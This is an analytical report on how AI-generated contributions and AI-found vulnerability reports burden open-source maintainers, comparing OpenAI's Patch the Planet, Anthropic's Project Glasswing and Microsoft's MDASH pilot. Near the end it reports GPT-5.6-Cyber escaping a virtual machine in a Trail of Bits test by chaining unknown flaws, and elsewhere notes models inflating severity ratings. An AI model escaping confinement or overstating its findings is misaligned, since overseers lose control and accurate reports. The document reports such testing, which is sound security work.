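The best recent figures come from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, which Zorz reported in October.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Share of pull requests that are low quality or AI-generated, all projects | About one in four |
| The same, in projects with more than 50 contributors | Close to a third |
| Projects with a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions | About a third |
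| Projects that ban them | One in ten |
| Maintainers who use AI to help vet contributions | Three in four |
| Contributors who say they check AI-written code line by line and test it fully | Six in ten |
| Contributors who never mention that they used AI | About one in five |

The first two rows are maintainers' estimates, not counts, and the category "low quality or AI-generated" would cover both a careful patch written with AI and a careless one written by hand. The figures therefore show how much of the queue maintainers regard with suspicion, which may differ from how much of it is bad. The sample of 234 people is also small. Even if the Linux Foundation had chosen them at random, the share of projects with a ban could be about four percentage points higher or lower than one in ten.

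Although large projects have more reviewers, their maintainers reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. They now worry most about burnout, whereas maintainers of smaller projects worry most about code quality. One likely reason is that a famous project attracts many more strangers, while only a few trusted people can approve changes.

Contributors described their own habits more favourably, and very few admitted to sending unchecked code. Both accounts could be right, because a few careless people can send a large share of the pull requests. Contributors may also overstate how careful they are, and those who answer a Linux Foundation survey are probably more committed than someone sending a first patch to a project they barely know.

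Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts the time they spend writing code by about half and the time they spend reviewing it by over 40%. However, if contributors used all their saved time to send twice as many changes, and each took 40% less time to review, total review work would still rise by 20%. The savings are also smaller on harder work, and roughly a fifth of developers said AI slows them down on the most complex tasks.

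Newcomers add to this work. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for new people to take part, but more said that newcomers need extra mentoring than said they need less. The mentors are usually the maintainers who already have the longer queue. Before AI, the effort of writing a patch showed that a newcomer was at least serious, and a maintainer could hope that an hour of teaching would produce a regular contributor. That hour is harder to justify if the newcomer only passes the maintainer's comments on to a model.

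Six authors writing for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion in an analysis summarised by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. They accept that AI-written code may improve as the models do, but say a human will still have to assess the added volume of code. They also warn that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself, which is another reason to treat the survey as a rough guide.

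The ACM paper links the review load to money. It cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, yet most users pay nothing. Income is also very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million. Stenberg adds in his slides that most projects have a single maintainer, and that many of these maintainers work in their spare time. Such a project would benefit more from a second reviewer than from another source of bug reports.

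### Accepting AI under conditions

In its draft policy on AI tools, the compiler project LLVM draws partly on an idea from the writer Nadia Eghbal (quoted in Willison, 2025). A contribution is "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the project. A patch that fixes a rare display error but takes three hours to review may be extractive even if every line is correct.

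This test would allow a good patch and reject a bad one, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI matters to the test because it reduces the work of writing a patch more than the work of reviewing one. Few people sent changes of little value when each took a day to write, but many more will when one takes five minutes.

Most projects with a written policy ask contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result. The Linux kernel, for example, asks for an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model behind a change. This lets maintainers decide how closely to read a patch. It would also help them find the affected code later if a model turned out to make a characteristic mistake. But the rule depends on honesty, and a fifth of the contributors in the survey never mention AI.

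Angie Byron, who leads applied AI work at the website system Drupal, has a condition for contributors that is also the title of her RedMonk interview, *Don't Submit Code You Don't Understand*. Maintainers often cannot tell whether a contributor is a person or an agent, and Byron argues that this disrupts how projects award credit and trust. A long list of accepted patches used to be evidence that someone had learned the codebase, but an agent can now build up the same list for a person who has learned very little.

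Other projects are still deciding on their rules. In August 2026, Open Channels FM's *Linux Foundation OpenMDW and Debian AI Rules Highlight Open Source Challenges* reported that Debian was considering rules for AI-generated code. More than half of the projects in the survey had no written policy or were still working on one. Maintainers without rules mostly read the code themselves or trusted contributors they knew, and about a quarter had no particular check.

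### Refusing AI code, or all outside code

Some projects refused AI-written code well before the current models appeared. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, including the energy that AI systems use. A month later, the developers of the operating system NetBSD began to presume that model-generated code is "tainted" and to require written approval before anyone adds it. In 2025, the developers of QEMU, which simulates computers in software, refused AI-written contributions on legal grounds.

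The quality argument has weakened since 2024, and the improvement that OpenSSF describes is a good reason to revisit it. The other two arguments, including the objection to AI's energy use, do not depend on how well the code works.

Some maintainers worry that AI-generated code could infringe copyright. Models learn from huge amounts of existing code, some of it under licences that set conditions on copying. If a model reproduces code from a program with a stricter licence than the project's, the project could unknowingly distribute that code without permission. QEMU requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its developers doubted that anyone could honestly certify this for a model's output.

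A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, shows that the law on AI rewrites is unsettled. In March 2026 its maintainer rewrote the library with Anthropic's Claude and changed the licence, according to *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026). The old licence, the LGPL, requires people who distribute modified versions to share their changes, while the new one, the MIT licence, allows almost any use. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, objected that this was not a "clean-room" rewrite, in which programmers work from a description without having seen the old code. The lawyer Richard Fontana saw no basis for keeping the LGPL, and another lawyer, Heather Meeker, thinks he is probably right, but no court has ruled on the question.

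The danger is smaller for a typical security patch. There are only a few sensible ways to write a one-line length check, so it is hard to claim that anyone owns it. The concern applies more to larger additions, such as the features Trail of Bits proposed to RustCrypto.

Other maintainers no longer accept pull requests from anyone, and Bleasel refers to a growing list of such projects. tldraw, a drawing library, began closing outside pull requests in January 2026. These maintainers keep control of their time but lose careful contributors, including people who might have become maintainers. Users can still change their own copies, and Bleasel cites an argument by the programmer Simon Willison that AI finally makes this practical for ordinary users, who can have an agent repair a library for them. A private repair takes none of the maintainer's time, but if it fixes a vulnerability, everyone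 else remains exposed.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, went further and closed its source code in April, though it left a smaller version available under the MIT licence. It said that AI scanners make publishing code "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Discourse, which makes forum software, disagreed a few days later and kept its code open. Bleasel sides with Discourse, arguing that trust in open-source software comes from the people who read the code.

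Cal.com is right that access to source code makes it easier for attackers to find flaws. But its older code was public for years, so attackers can still study it for any flaws that remain. Closing the code also stops outsiders from finding and reporting new flaws. The choice makes more sense for a company that can pay for its own searches than for a volunteer project that relies on outsiders for free security work.

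### The argument that refusal does not keep AI away

Refusing AI contributions does not stop other people from using AI to search the code. Cuza (2026) made this point in April about the BSD operating systems, which include FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD. In *BSD’s Cannot Ignore LLMs*, he wrote that "people using them are not ignoring BSDs". He was responding to Anthropic's article about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had been used to look for flaws in OpenBSD. He considered the article effectively an advertisement, but still thought the danger was serious and that the projects would have to react faster.

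ISRG, the non-profit that runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects thorough AI audits to make some important programs harder to attack. It expects projects that lack the means or motivation for such audits to become "extremely vulnerable". Some of these projects cannot afford the models or have too few developers. Others could check their own code but not the libraries it depends on, and some have maintainers who are sceptical of AI or opposed to it.

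The prediction assumes that attackers will search every neglected project, which takes effort even with AI. They have little reason to attack a program that hardly anyone uses. The argument is strong for widely used programs, and it mainly supports accepting bug reports. NetBSD's rule applies to code that its developers add, so they could accept a report of a bug found by AI and write the fix by hand. Patch the Planet already allows for this. Go's maintainers asked for issues without patches, and aiohttp's wrote their own fixes.

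### Dependence on AI companies

Maintainers who accept AI help may come to depend on whoever provides it. Karan Saini, a researcher at OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, is concerned about how fixes reach users. Saini writes in *Security and Vendor response* that companies selling protection from AI-discovered flaws commonly collect findings in private, develop and test fixes under embargo, and deliver the repaired software to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public learns of the flaws.

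The companies argue that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours, so prompt disclosure now helps attackers. Saini worries that the security of open-source software will increasingly depend on commercial subscriptions and membership schemes. The code would still be free, but a small web host outside these schemes would receive a fix at the same time as attackers.

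Patch the Planet mostly avoids this problem because its fixes go into the original project, where everyone can get them. The PHP release was closer to the pattern Saini describes, since vendors had the fix before the public did. However, small hosts also benefited from updates that distributions had prepared in advance.

Maintainers can also become dependent on the tools. A maintainer who reorganises triage around the programme's six-month subscription may be unable to afford the tools once it ends. According to the ACM paper, restricting the best security models to trusted users is unlikely to achieve much, because general-purpose models keep getting stronger. If so, a project could switch to another company's model, such as Claude, which was used to find one zlib flaw. The project would then depend less on OpenAI but would still need a budget for some AI service.

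### What participating maintainers said

Trail of Bits publishes nine comments from maintainers on the programme's page, all favourable. Four compare the programme's reports with other AI-generated ones. One project had been audited the year before and had then received "countless" AI-generated reports listing every minor fault. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days, and the maintainer rated its reports above all others received that year. Another maintainer wrote that the engineers found old bugs that several audits and an extensive AI search had missed.

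Six of the nine praise the engineers as well as the findings. Maintainers mention the initial conversation about where to look, the extra tests, and the relief of handing triage to an experienced cryptography reviewer. One also valued that the search uncovered undocumented design decisions, some as much as 30 years old. The comments therefore support the combination of engineer and model, but they are poor evidence for the model alone, because a skilled engineer decided which of its findings the maintainers saw.

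Comments from two maintainers, both meant as praise, suggest how much work the findings create. One said their project now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports", many with proposed fixes. The other said it would take a while to get through all the findings. If a volunteer needed half an hour for each of 200 reports and had five hours a week for the project, the reports would take 20 weeks.

The selection of these comments strongly favours the programme. Trail of Bits first tried to pair its engineers with "every open-source maintainer they can contact", and maintainers who joined later applied through a form. Those who dislike AI had little reason to answer or apply. Trail of Bits then chose which participants to quote. The comments show that some experienced maintainers found the work very useful, but not how common that opinion is, even among participants.

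The page gives the number of codebases under review but not the number of maintainers who turned the offer down. The clearest sign of disagreement from inside the programme is that freenginx's maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, as flyingpenguin reported. A survey of every participant and of those who declined would be much better evidence of maintainers' views than nine selected comments.

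### What human checking can and cannot fix

OpenAI says it built the programme to reduce maintainers' burden, "not add to it", by having security engineers review findings first. This addresses the complaint about slop, because an engineer who reads the threat model and reproduces each bug before reporting it filters out the reports that waste the most time. The nine comments are consistent with that. Maintainers also know who is responsible for a report and can ask that person questions, which solves part of the trust problem that Byron describes.

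Checking reports does not remove the work that real bugs create. Two-thirds of the reports on the programme's tracker had no patch, although some will turn out not to need one. A patch saves the maintainer from writing the fix, but somebody must still review it, release it and deal with any side effects years after the engineer has moved to another project. By Eghbal's test, a report of a serious vulnerability with a clean patch is nearly always worth this effort, but a report of a trivial one may be extractive even if accurate. The engineers could therefore help some projects most by holding back the least important findings until the maintainers ask for them.

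Copyright is also unresolved. An engineer can confirm that a patch works, but usually cannot tell whether the model copied part of it from its training data. For a maintainer who shares QEMU's doubts, the simplest solution is to accept the report and have a person write the code. That would take longer, and the person would have to avoid copying the model's patch. This compromise would not satisfy maintainers who reject AI because of its energy use, since they object to using it to find bugs as well as to write patches.

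The programme also has little control over bug reports from outsiders. Maintainers who join will still receive poor ones, as PHP's team did, although written security guidance can filter out some of them.

The programme's size also limits its benefit. If all 25 engineers from the opening sprint worked on it for 50 weeks a year, each spending a week per project, they could visit 1,250 projects a year. That would include many important projects, but most projects with a single maintainer would never get a visit. Those that did would still need someone to do the work afterwards, and the programme offers engineers, patches and AI subscriptions but no pay for maintainers.

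## Similar programmes from Anthropic and GitHub

Patch the Planet assigns an engineer to each project. Anthropic instead scans more than 1,000 open-source projects from outside and reports any bugs it finds to the maintainers. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft have sent closely checked bug reports to just six projects.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that build or run software many others depend on. The project had about 50 partners by late May, including Cloudflare and Mozilla. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

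Partners use Mythos mainly on their own software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These companies can assign paid staff to fix the bugs.

The counts that Anthropic has updated since then come from a separate search, in which it runs Mythos and other Claude models on open-source code. One of the vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so host a fake bank website that looked genuine to a visitor's device. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the vulnerability.

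Most of the maintainers who receive these reports have no access to Mythos, but in October Anthropic gave them an indirect way to use it. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service that searches a project with Mythos and other Claude models and sends the maintainers reports with proposed fixes.

### Two routes to a maintainer

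Anthropic passes some findings to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the bug, reassesses its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Trail of Bits' engineers do similar work, but they also spend a week with the project.

Other findings go straight to the maintainer without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainer asked for them. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports this way, and Anthropic (2026) warns on its public dashboard that they may contain false positives. A maintainer with good tools and spare time might prefer to get everything at once, but for anyone else, unchecked reports bring back the triage work that Patch the Planet tries to remove.

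Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that a human researcher has generally reviewed each report, which is hard to reconcile with that 63%. Under the policy, Anthropic also labels bugs discovered by AI, includes a candidate patch where its tools produce one, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

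Anthropic currently allows 90 days before it publishes a vulnerability, but it will shorten the deadline for those it reports from 1 January 2027. The default will be 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. In May the company said that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days would often be enough. However, PHP's developers needed 71 days to fix the memory-limit flaw. A case like that would depend on the longer extension that Anthropic reserves the right to grant for exceptionally complex repairs.

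### What Anthropic has counted

The May figures below come from Anthropic's first progress report and from the totals that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures are from the current dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities ("candidates") | 23,019 | 37,966 |
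| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported vulnerabilities with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent new reports faster than maintainers fixed old ones, so the number without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

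In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, it could miss fixes that maintainers made without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason explains much less now. Even if all 629 patches were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no known fix after more than five months. Some presumably never needed a fix, since most were sent unchecked.

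The outside firms are a bottleneck too. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, 17% of the candidates, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Only 1,862 reports had gone out by this route. Some of the other confirmed findings may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The 94.2% is more informative than anything on Trail of Bits' tracker, which gives no false-positive rate. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model. Trail of Bits' engineers try to remove both before they report anything. The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, because the firms prioritise those that look most serious.

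The vulnerabilities Anthropic has published are concentrated in a few projects, as are Patch the Planet's merged fixes. Of the 95 CVEs listed on the dashboard, 37 are in wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP or the office suite LibreOffice.

### Outside checks on the figures

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" in the May report and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

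Anthropic's ledger of hashes partly answers this. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding early and the details after the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since. The method cannot show that a bug is real or serious, and most of the details are still secret.

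When the project was almost five months old, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 202 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, a result of leaving findings in a queue.

Garrity also doubted the true-positive rate, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawal need not mean a false positive, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new hash. He was right to suspect that the records were untidy, though. He counted only two entries marked as duplicates, but in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another.

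His comparison of severity ratings is the most useful result for maintainers. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms reviewed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real bugs but only 62.4% as high or critical. Trail of Bits found that OpenAI's models also overstated severity, so the problem does not seem to be limited to one company's models.

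### How much Mythos improved bug-finding

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an AI research group, separates finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit for it. The evidence of a jump in capability was clear for writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. It put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausibly three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of it.

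The ability to find bugs was harder to measure because the available benchmarks had become too easy for the models, so Epoch AI counted serious CVEs at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, which coincides with Glasswing's launch. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and an organisation that searches ten times as much code will find more bugs even if the new model is no better than the old one.

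cURL was a hard test, since several AI tools had already searched it. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities there, of which one was real and of low severity. Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced issues than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this to mean that those tools had already found what Mythos would have found. That may be true of Mythos, but cURL still had bugs left. Trail of Bits' tracker lists 21 merged fixes for it, although many may be ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

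Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much Mythos improved bug-finding for a fixed budget, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Being able to write an exploit helps reduce false positives, because a working attack proves that the bug exists. Garrity's later figures suggest that the severity ratings still needed correcting, even if they were better than before.

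For Patch the Planet, fewer false positives may matter more than a longer list of bugs. The review is also a reason not to measure a model's skill by its number of findings, which depends heavily on how much code somebody paid to search.

### The MDASH pilot

MDASH is the codename for Microsoft's "multi-model agentic scanning harness", in which several models and agents look for vulnerabilities and test one another's findings. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced it in May as a tool for the company's own engineers and a few customers. Several of MDASH's builders came from Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for systems that find and patch bugs automatically.

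InfoQ (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, slightly above the 85.6% that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June. The gap means little, since Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly exhausted as a test, partly because about 5% of its tasks describe the vulnerability too vaguely.

In November GitHub and Microsoft published the results of a pilot on open-source software. The Taiwanese news report 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) gives the steps:

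1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.
2. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Labs confirmed the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each.
4. The maintainers received the results as private reports.

Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the scan produced "thousands of raw AI findings" and that 99 reports remained after the checks. If there were at least 2,000 raw findings, at most 5% became reports. The rest were not necessarily false, because many would have been repeats of the same bug.

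By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities (56%), and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. The manual checks took about two days of a researcher's time per project, which is a lot, but they replaced work that maintainers would otherwise have had to do. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start, and that the checked reports made this much faster. At the old rate, the average project's 16 or 17 reports would have taken between eight and 17 hours to read and understand.

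The six projects may have been unusually well prepared. All had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which provides money, training and expert advice. A project without such support might have fixed fewer than 56%. Even with this support, repairs depended on maintainers' limited time, according to a Netty maintainer, who said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced a further $5.5 million for the fund in cash and Microsoft cloud credits.

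### Alpha-Omega and money for repairs

Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation initiative that funds PHP's security team, mostly pays for the work that follows a bug report. Some of its money comes from the companies whose models produce the reports. According to SecurityBrief, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the March fund that also pays for Rust's security engineer. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process and triage reports. Alpha-Omega has also taken part in scanning, including the Mythos search of PHP, but paying someone like Volker Dusch helps relieve the shortage of people to handle reports, which another scan would worsen.

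Anthropic announced a $35 million fund in August. TNW (2026) reports that its grants will support patching in widely used projects, tools that automate scanning and repair, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The fund consists of credits, which presumably pay for the use of Claude and not for maintainers' time.

### Comparing the designs and the totals

| | Patch the Planet | Anthropic's open-source scan | MDASH pilot |
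|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Trail of Bits engineers and partners, with OpenAI's models | Anthropic, with Mythos and other Claude models | Microsoft, with MAI Cyber |
| Who checks | An engineer, for every security finding | One of six outside firms, for about 37% of reports | GitHub Security Lab, then seven Microsoft researchers |
| Who writes the patch | Usually the engineer with an AI agent, sometimes the maintainer | The maintainer, sometimes starting from an AI-written candidate | The maintainer, starting from the researchers' suggested fix |
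| What the project receives | A week of an engineer's time, patches, tests, tools and AI subscriptions | Private reports, with a candidate patch where available | Private reports with suggested fixes |
| What is counted | Potential bugs reported, patches written and merged | Candidates, confirmed findings, reports, replies and patches | Checked reports, fixes and released fixes |
| Latest count | 472 merged fixes for 2,055 reports (23%) | 629 patches for 5,087 reports (12%) | 55 fixes for 99 reports (56%) |

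The percentages in the last row measure different things, so they don't rank the programmes. Suppose a model flags 1,000 suspected flaws in a library. Reviewers find that 300 are real, drop 100 of those because they fall outside the threat model, and report the other 200. The maintainer fixes 50, which is 25% of the reports, 17% of the real flaws and 5% of everything the model flagged. MDASH's 99 reports had already been through this kind of filtering, whereas most of Anthropic's 5,087 went out before anyone independent had checked them.

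"Fixed" also has more than one meaning. Trail of Bits counts a fix once a maintainer merges it, even if users cannot install it yet. On its dashboard, Anthropic describes a vulnerability as patched when maintainers have released a fix. By that stricter standard, the MDASH figure would fall from 56% to 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%.

The projects also differed. GitHub and Microsoft worked with six projects that already belonged to a support scheme, and Trail of Bits worked with maintainers who had agreed to take part. Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, some of which may have nobody available to respond. The number of reports per project does not explain Anthropic's low fix rate, since it sent an average of seven or eight, compared with 16 or 17 in the MDASH pilot and about 29 per codebase in Patch the Planet.

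The totals also cannot be added together, because two programmes may have reported the same bug. Anthropic and Microsoft both reported vulnerabilities in ImageMagick, and Anthropic and Calif both found some in FreeBSD. Counting CVEs instead would still count some findings twice, because at least four of Anthropic's have two CVEs each. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners found belong in a separate category, since many were in private code that the partners could fix without asking a volunteer.

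Anthropic has the data for a better test of whether maintainers are more likely to fix bugs that an outside firm has checked. Its two routes use the same models over the same months, but the dashboard's headline count combines the patches from both. The test would need a separate fix rate for each route, comparing bugs of similar severity.

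## How the press and critics read OpenAI's motives

From the first day, reporters compared Patch the Planet with Anthropic's work. WIRED put the rivalry in its headline, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches new initiative to help find and patch open-source bugs* (2026) says it is hard not to read the launch as "a competitive swipe at Anthropic". Others have suggested that OpenAI wanted to sell security products, please governments or collect training data. OpenAI says it started the programme because maintainers need help with a growing number of reports.

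### What reporters added to the announcement

WIRED did most of the original reporting. It quoted Dan Guido of Trail of Bits and Fouad Matin, OpenAI's cyber tech lead, and published details missing from both companies' launch posts, such as Trail of Bits' unmetered access to the models. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

TechCrunch thought open source badly needed the help, but found it "somewhat unclear" how the programme would work in the long term and whether it would grow. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), an article about GPT-5.5-Cyber, briefly mentioned the programme. For a second article the next day, Axios asked the White House and OpenAI why that model had met so little political resistance, but neither responded.

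Engadget and SiliconANGLE mostly summarised what the companies had announced. Such summaries can lose important detail. For example, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, listed six vulnerabilities in dnsmasq, a small networking program, among OpenAI's results, while SiliconANGLE explained that Codex had flagged patterns matching four of the six.

Some later coverage added little. Begeek's *OpenAI veut “patcher la planète” du logiciel libre* (2026) appeared two days after TechCrunch's article and made nearly all the same points, including the doubts about duration and the dig at Anthropic. ICTjournal's *OpenAI mobilise l’IA pour corriger les failles open source* (2026) is credited to a journalist and a "NetzKI Bot". The many articles reporting "hundreds" of bugs do not independently confirm the figure, which always came from OpenAI and Trail of Bits.

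### Would it last?

The programme grew after the launch. A copy of OpenAI's Daybreak page archived in August listed 41 codebases, 858 issues and 143 accepted patches. Trail of Bits' tracker, evidently updated later, lists more than three times as many merged patches, although nearly half are for Scapy. Patch the Planet was still active in October, when OpenAI published its plan for coordinated responses after the PHP release.

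The programme's funding is less clear. On its page, OpenAI promises $17 million in "API credits and direct support" for open-source security, including the work with Trail of Bits and Calif, but does not say how much of that is cash, how much goes to Patch the Planet, or how long it has to last. The split between cash and credits matters because credits can be spent only on OpenAI's own models and probably cost the company less than their face value. Axios wrote that OpenAI was "helping fund" the programme, which could mean there are other funders, but named none. Guido's promise of long-term work therefore depends largely on a company that has not published an end date or a budget for the programme.

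### Rivalry with Anthropic

SiliconANGLE called the timing of Patch the Planet notable because it left OpenAI "room to press its case". OpenAI launched the programme two and a half months after Anthropic's Project Glasswing began, and just after Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because of US export controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 1.8 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark.

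However, the withdrawal cannot explain why the work began, because reports on Trail of Bits' tracker peaked on 2 June and Lawfare dates the government's action to 12 June. OpenAI may still have timed the announcement to take advantage of Anthropic's absence, but no source shows that it did.

Glasswing is a more plausible influence. Cyber Magazine (2026) presented OpenAI's cyber models and Daybreak as an attempt to "solidify its position" after the attention Mythos received. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for security customers, but the claim that this competition led OpenAI to start a patching programme is only an inference. OpenAI may also have learned from Glasswing that such work was possible and useful.

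### Improving AI's reputation among maintainers

Guido told WIRED that the programme was also meant to help open-source developers "see the benefits and not just the downsides of AI coding tools". Matin said maintainers work "out of love of open source" and now have to review "slop CVEs". Techzine asked how OpenAI hoped to put "a positive spin" on AI's effect on open-source security.

Techzine's best example of a sceptic joining Patch the Planet was Daniel Stenberg, the leader of cURL, whom it described as a prominent critic of AI-generated reports. But Stenberg's view of such reports had already improved by April, so his participation in June was weak evidence that the programme could win over sceptics.

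Trying to improve a reputation can be sincere, since a maintainer who receives accurate reports and working patches has good reason to think better of AI. The motive would be a problem if it led the companies to hide poor results, which is hard to check because the tracker does not include counts of false positives or refused patches.

### Selling security products

OpenAI announced several commercial products alongside the programme. One was an updated plug-in for Codex Security, the scanner that participating projects can also receive. Another was the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets security companies use GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards in products they sell. According to Axios, approved organisations had previously used OpenAI's cyber models mainly on systems they owned or had permission to test.

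OpenAI's Daybreak page displays Patch the Planet's counts of issues and patches along with an invitation to partners to "build differentiated security offerings". This shows that OpenAI uses the programme in its marketing, but not that it started the programme for that purpose.

In August OpenAI let partners use its more specialised models in the same way. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large security company, began offering customers tests that use them. The company says in a promotional post that 36% of the weaknesses it found match no known CVE, often because they arise from a combination of gaps. Fixing open-source libraries would not remove many of those weaknesses, so the free programme and the paid tests hardly compete.

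The Stack, a technology news site, criticised the arrangement for creating "a segregated market for security tools". Only companies that OpenAI favours can sell the most advanced features, and their customers need those features to defend themselves against the same kind of model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of the advanced security requests in a test, compared with 2% for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol available to defenders in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. A company without access to the specialised model must hire a partner, use another developer's model or do the work by hand.

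OpenAI restricts the model to keep it from criminals, but the restriction also makes partners' access more valuable. The Stack's criticism applies less to Patch the Planet than to the partner products, because anyone can install the fixes for free.

### Winning governments' trust

OpenAI needs governments to accept its restricted models, and a programme that repairs open-source software is a good argument for accepting them. At the launch, OpenAI listed partnerships with seven countries and with European Union institutions. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), negotiations over access to Mythos, a similar model, were a major topic at the G7 summit the week before.

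Axios found no clear reason why OpenAI avoided the restrictions that Anthropic faced, so its reporting doesn't show that Patch the Planet helped. It did mention reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration. WIRED pointed to a simpler difference, that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public while OpenAI limited its new model to vetted users.

The PHP response is better evidence of a working relationship with governments. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI and its partners contacted two White House bodies, the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Responders had good reason to warn officials about flaws affecting so many websites, and OpenAI could benefit from being the company that warned them. No public document shows that it founded the programme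 to gain that benefit.

### Learning from security experts

Trail of Bits' engineers test OpenAI's models on difficult work and record where they fail. Their field reports describe inflated severity ratings, unread code and vague goals that never end. In another test, Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, and it succeeded three times. Trail of Bits says that in the last escape the model found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working attack. This information is valuable to OpenAI, which has to decide how to confine its models.

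OpenAI could learn this from the published reports alone. A stronger claim is that it trains its models on what the engineers and maintainers do. The only direct suggestion of this comes from *Codex for open source*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News about an earlier OpenAI offer to maintainers, where one user wrote, "my guess is they get high quality training data." The user gave no evidence.

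### Reducing harm that OpenAI's models make more likely

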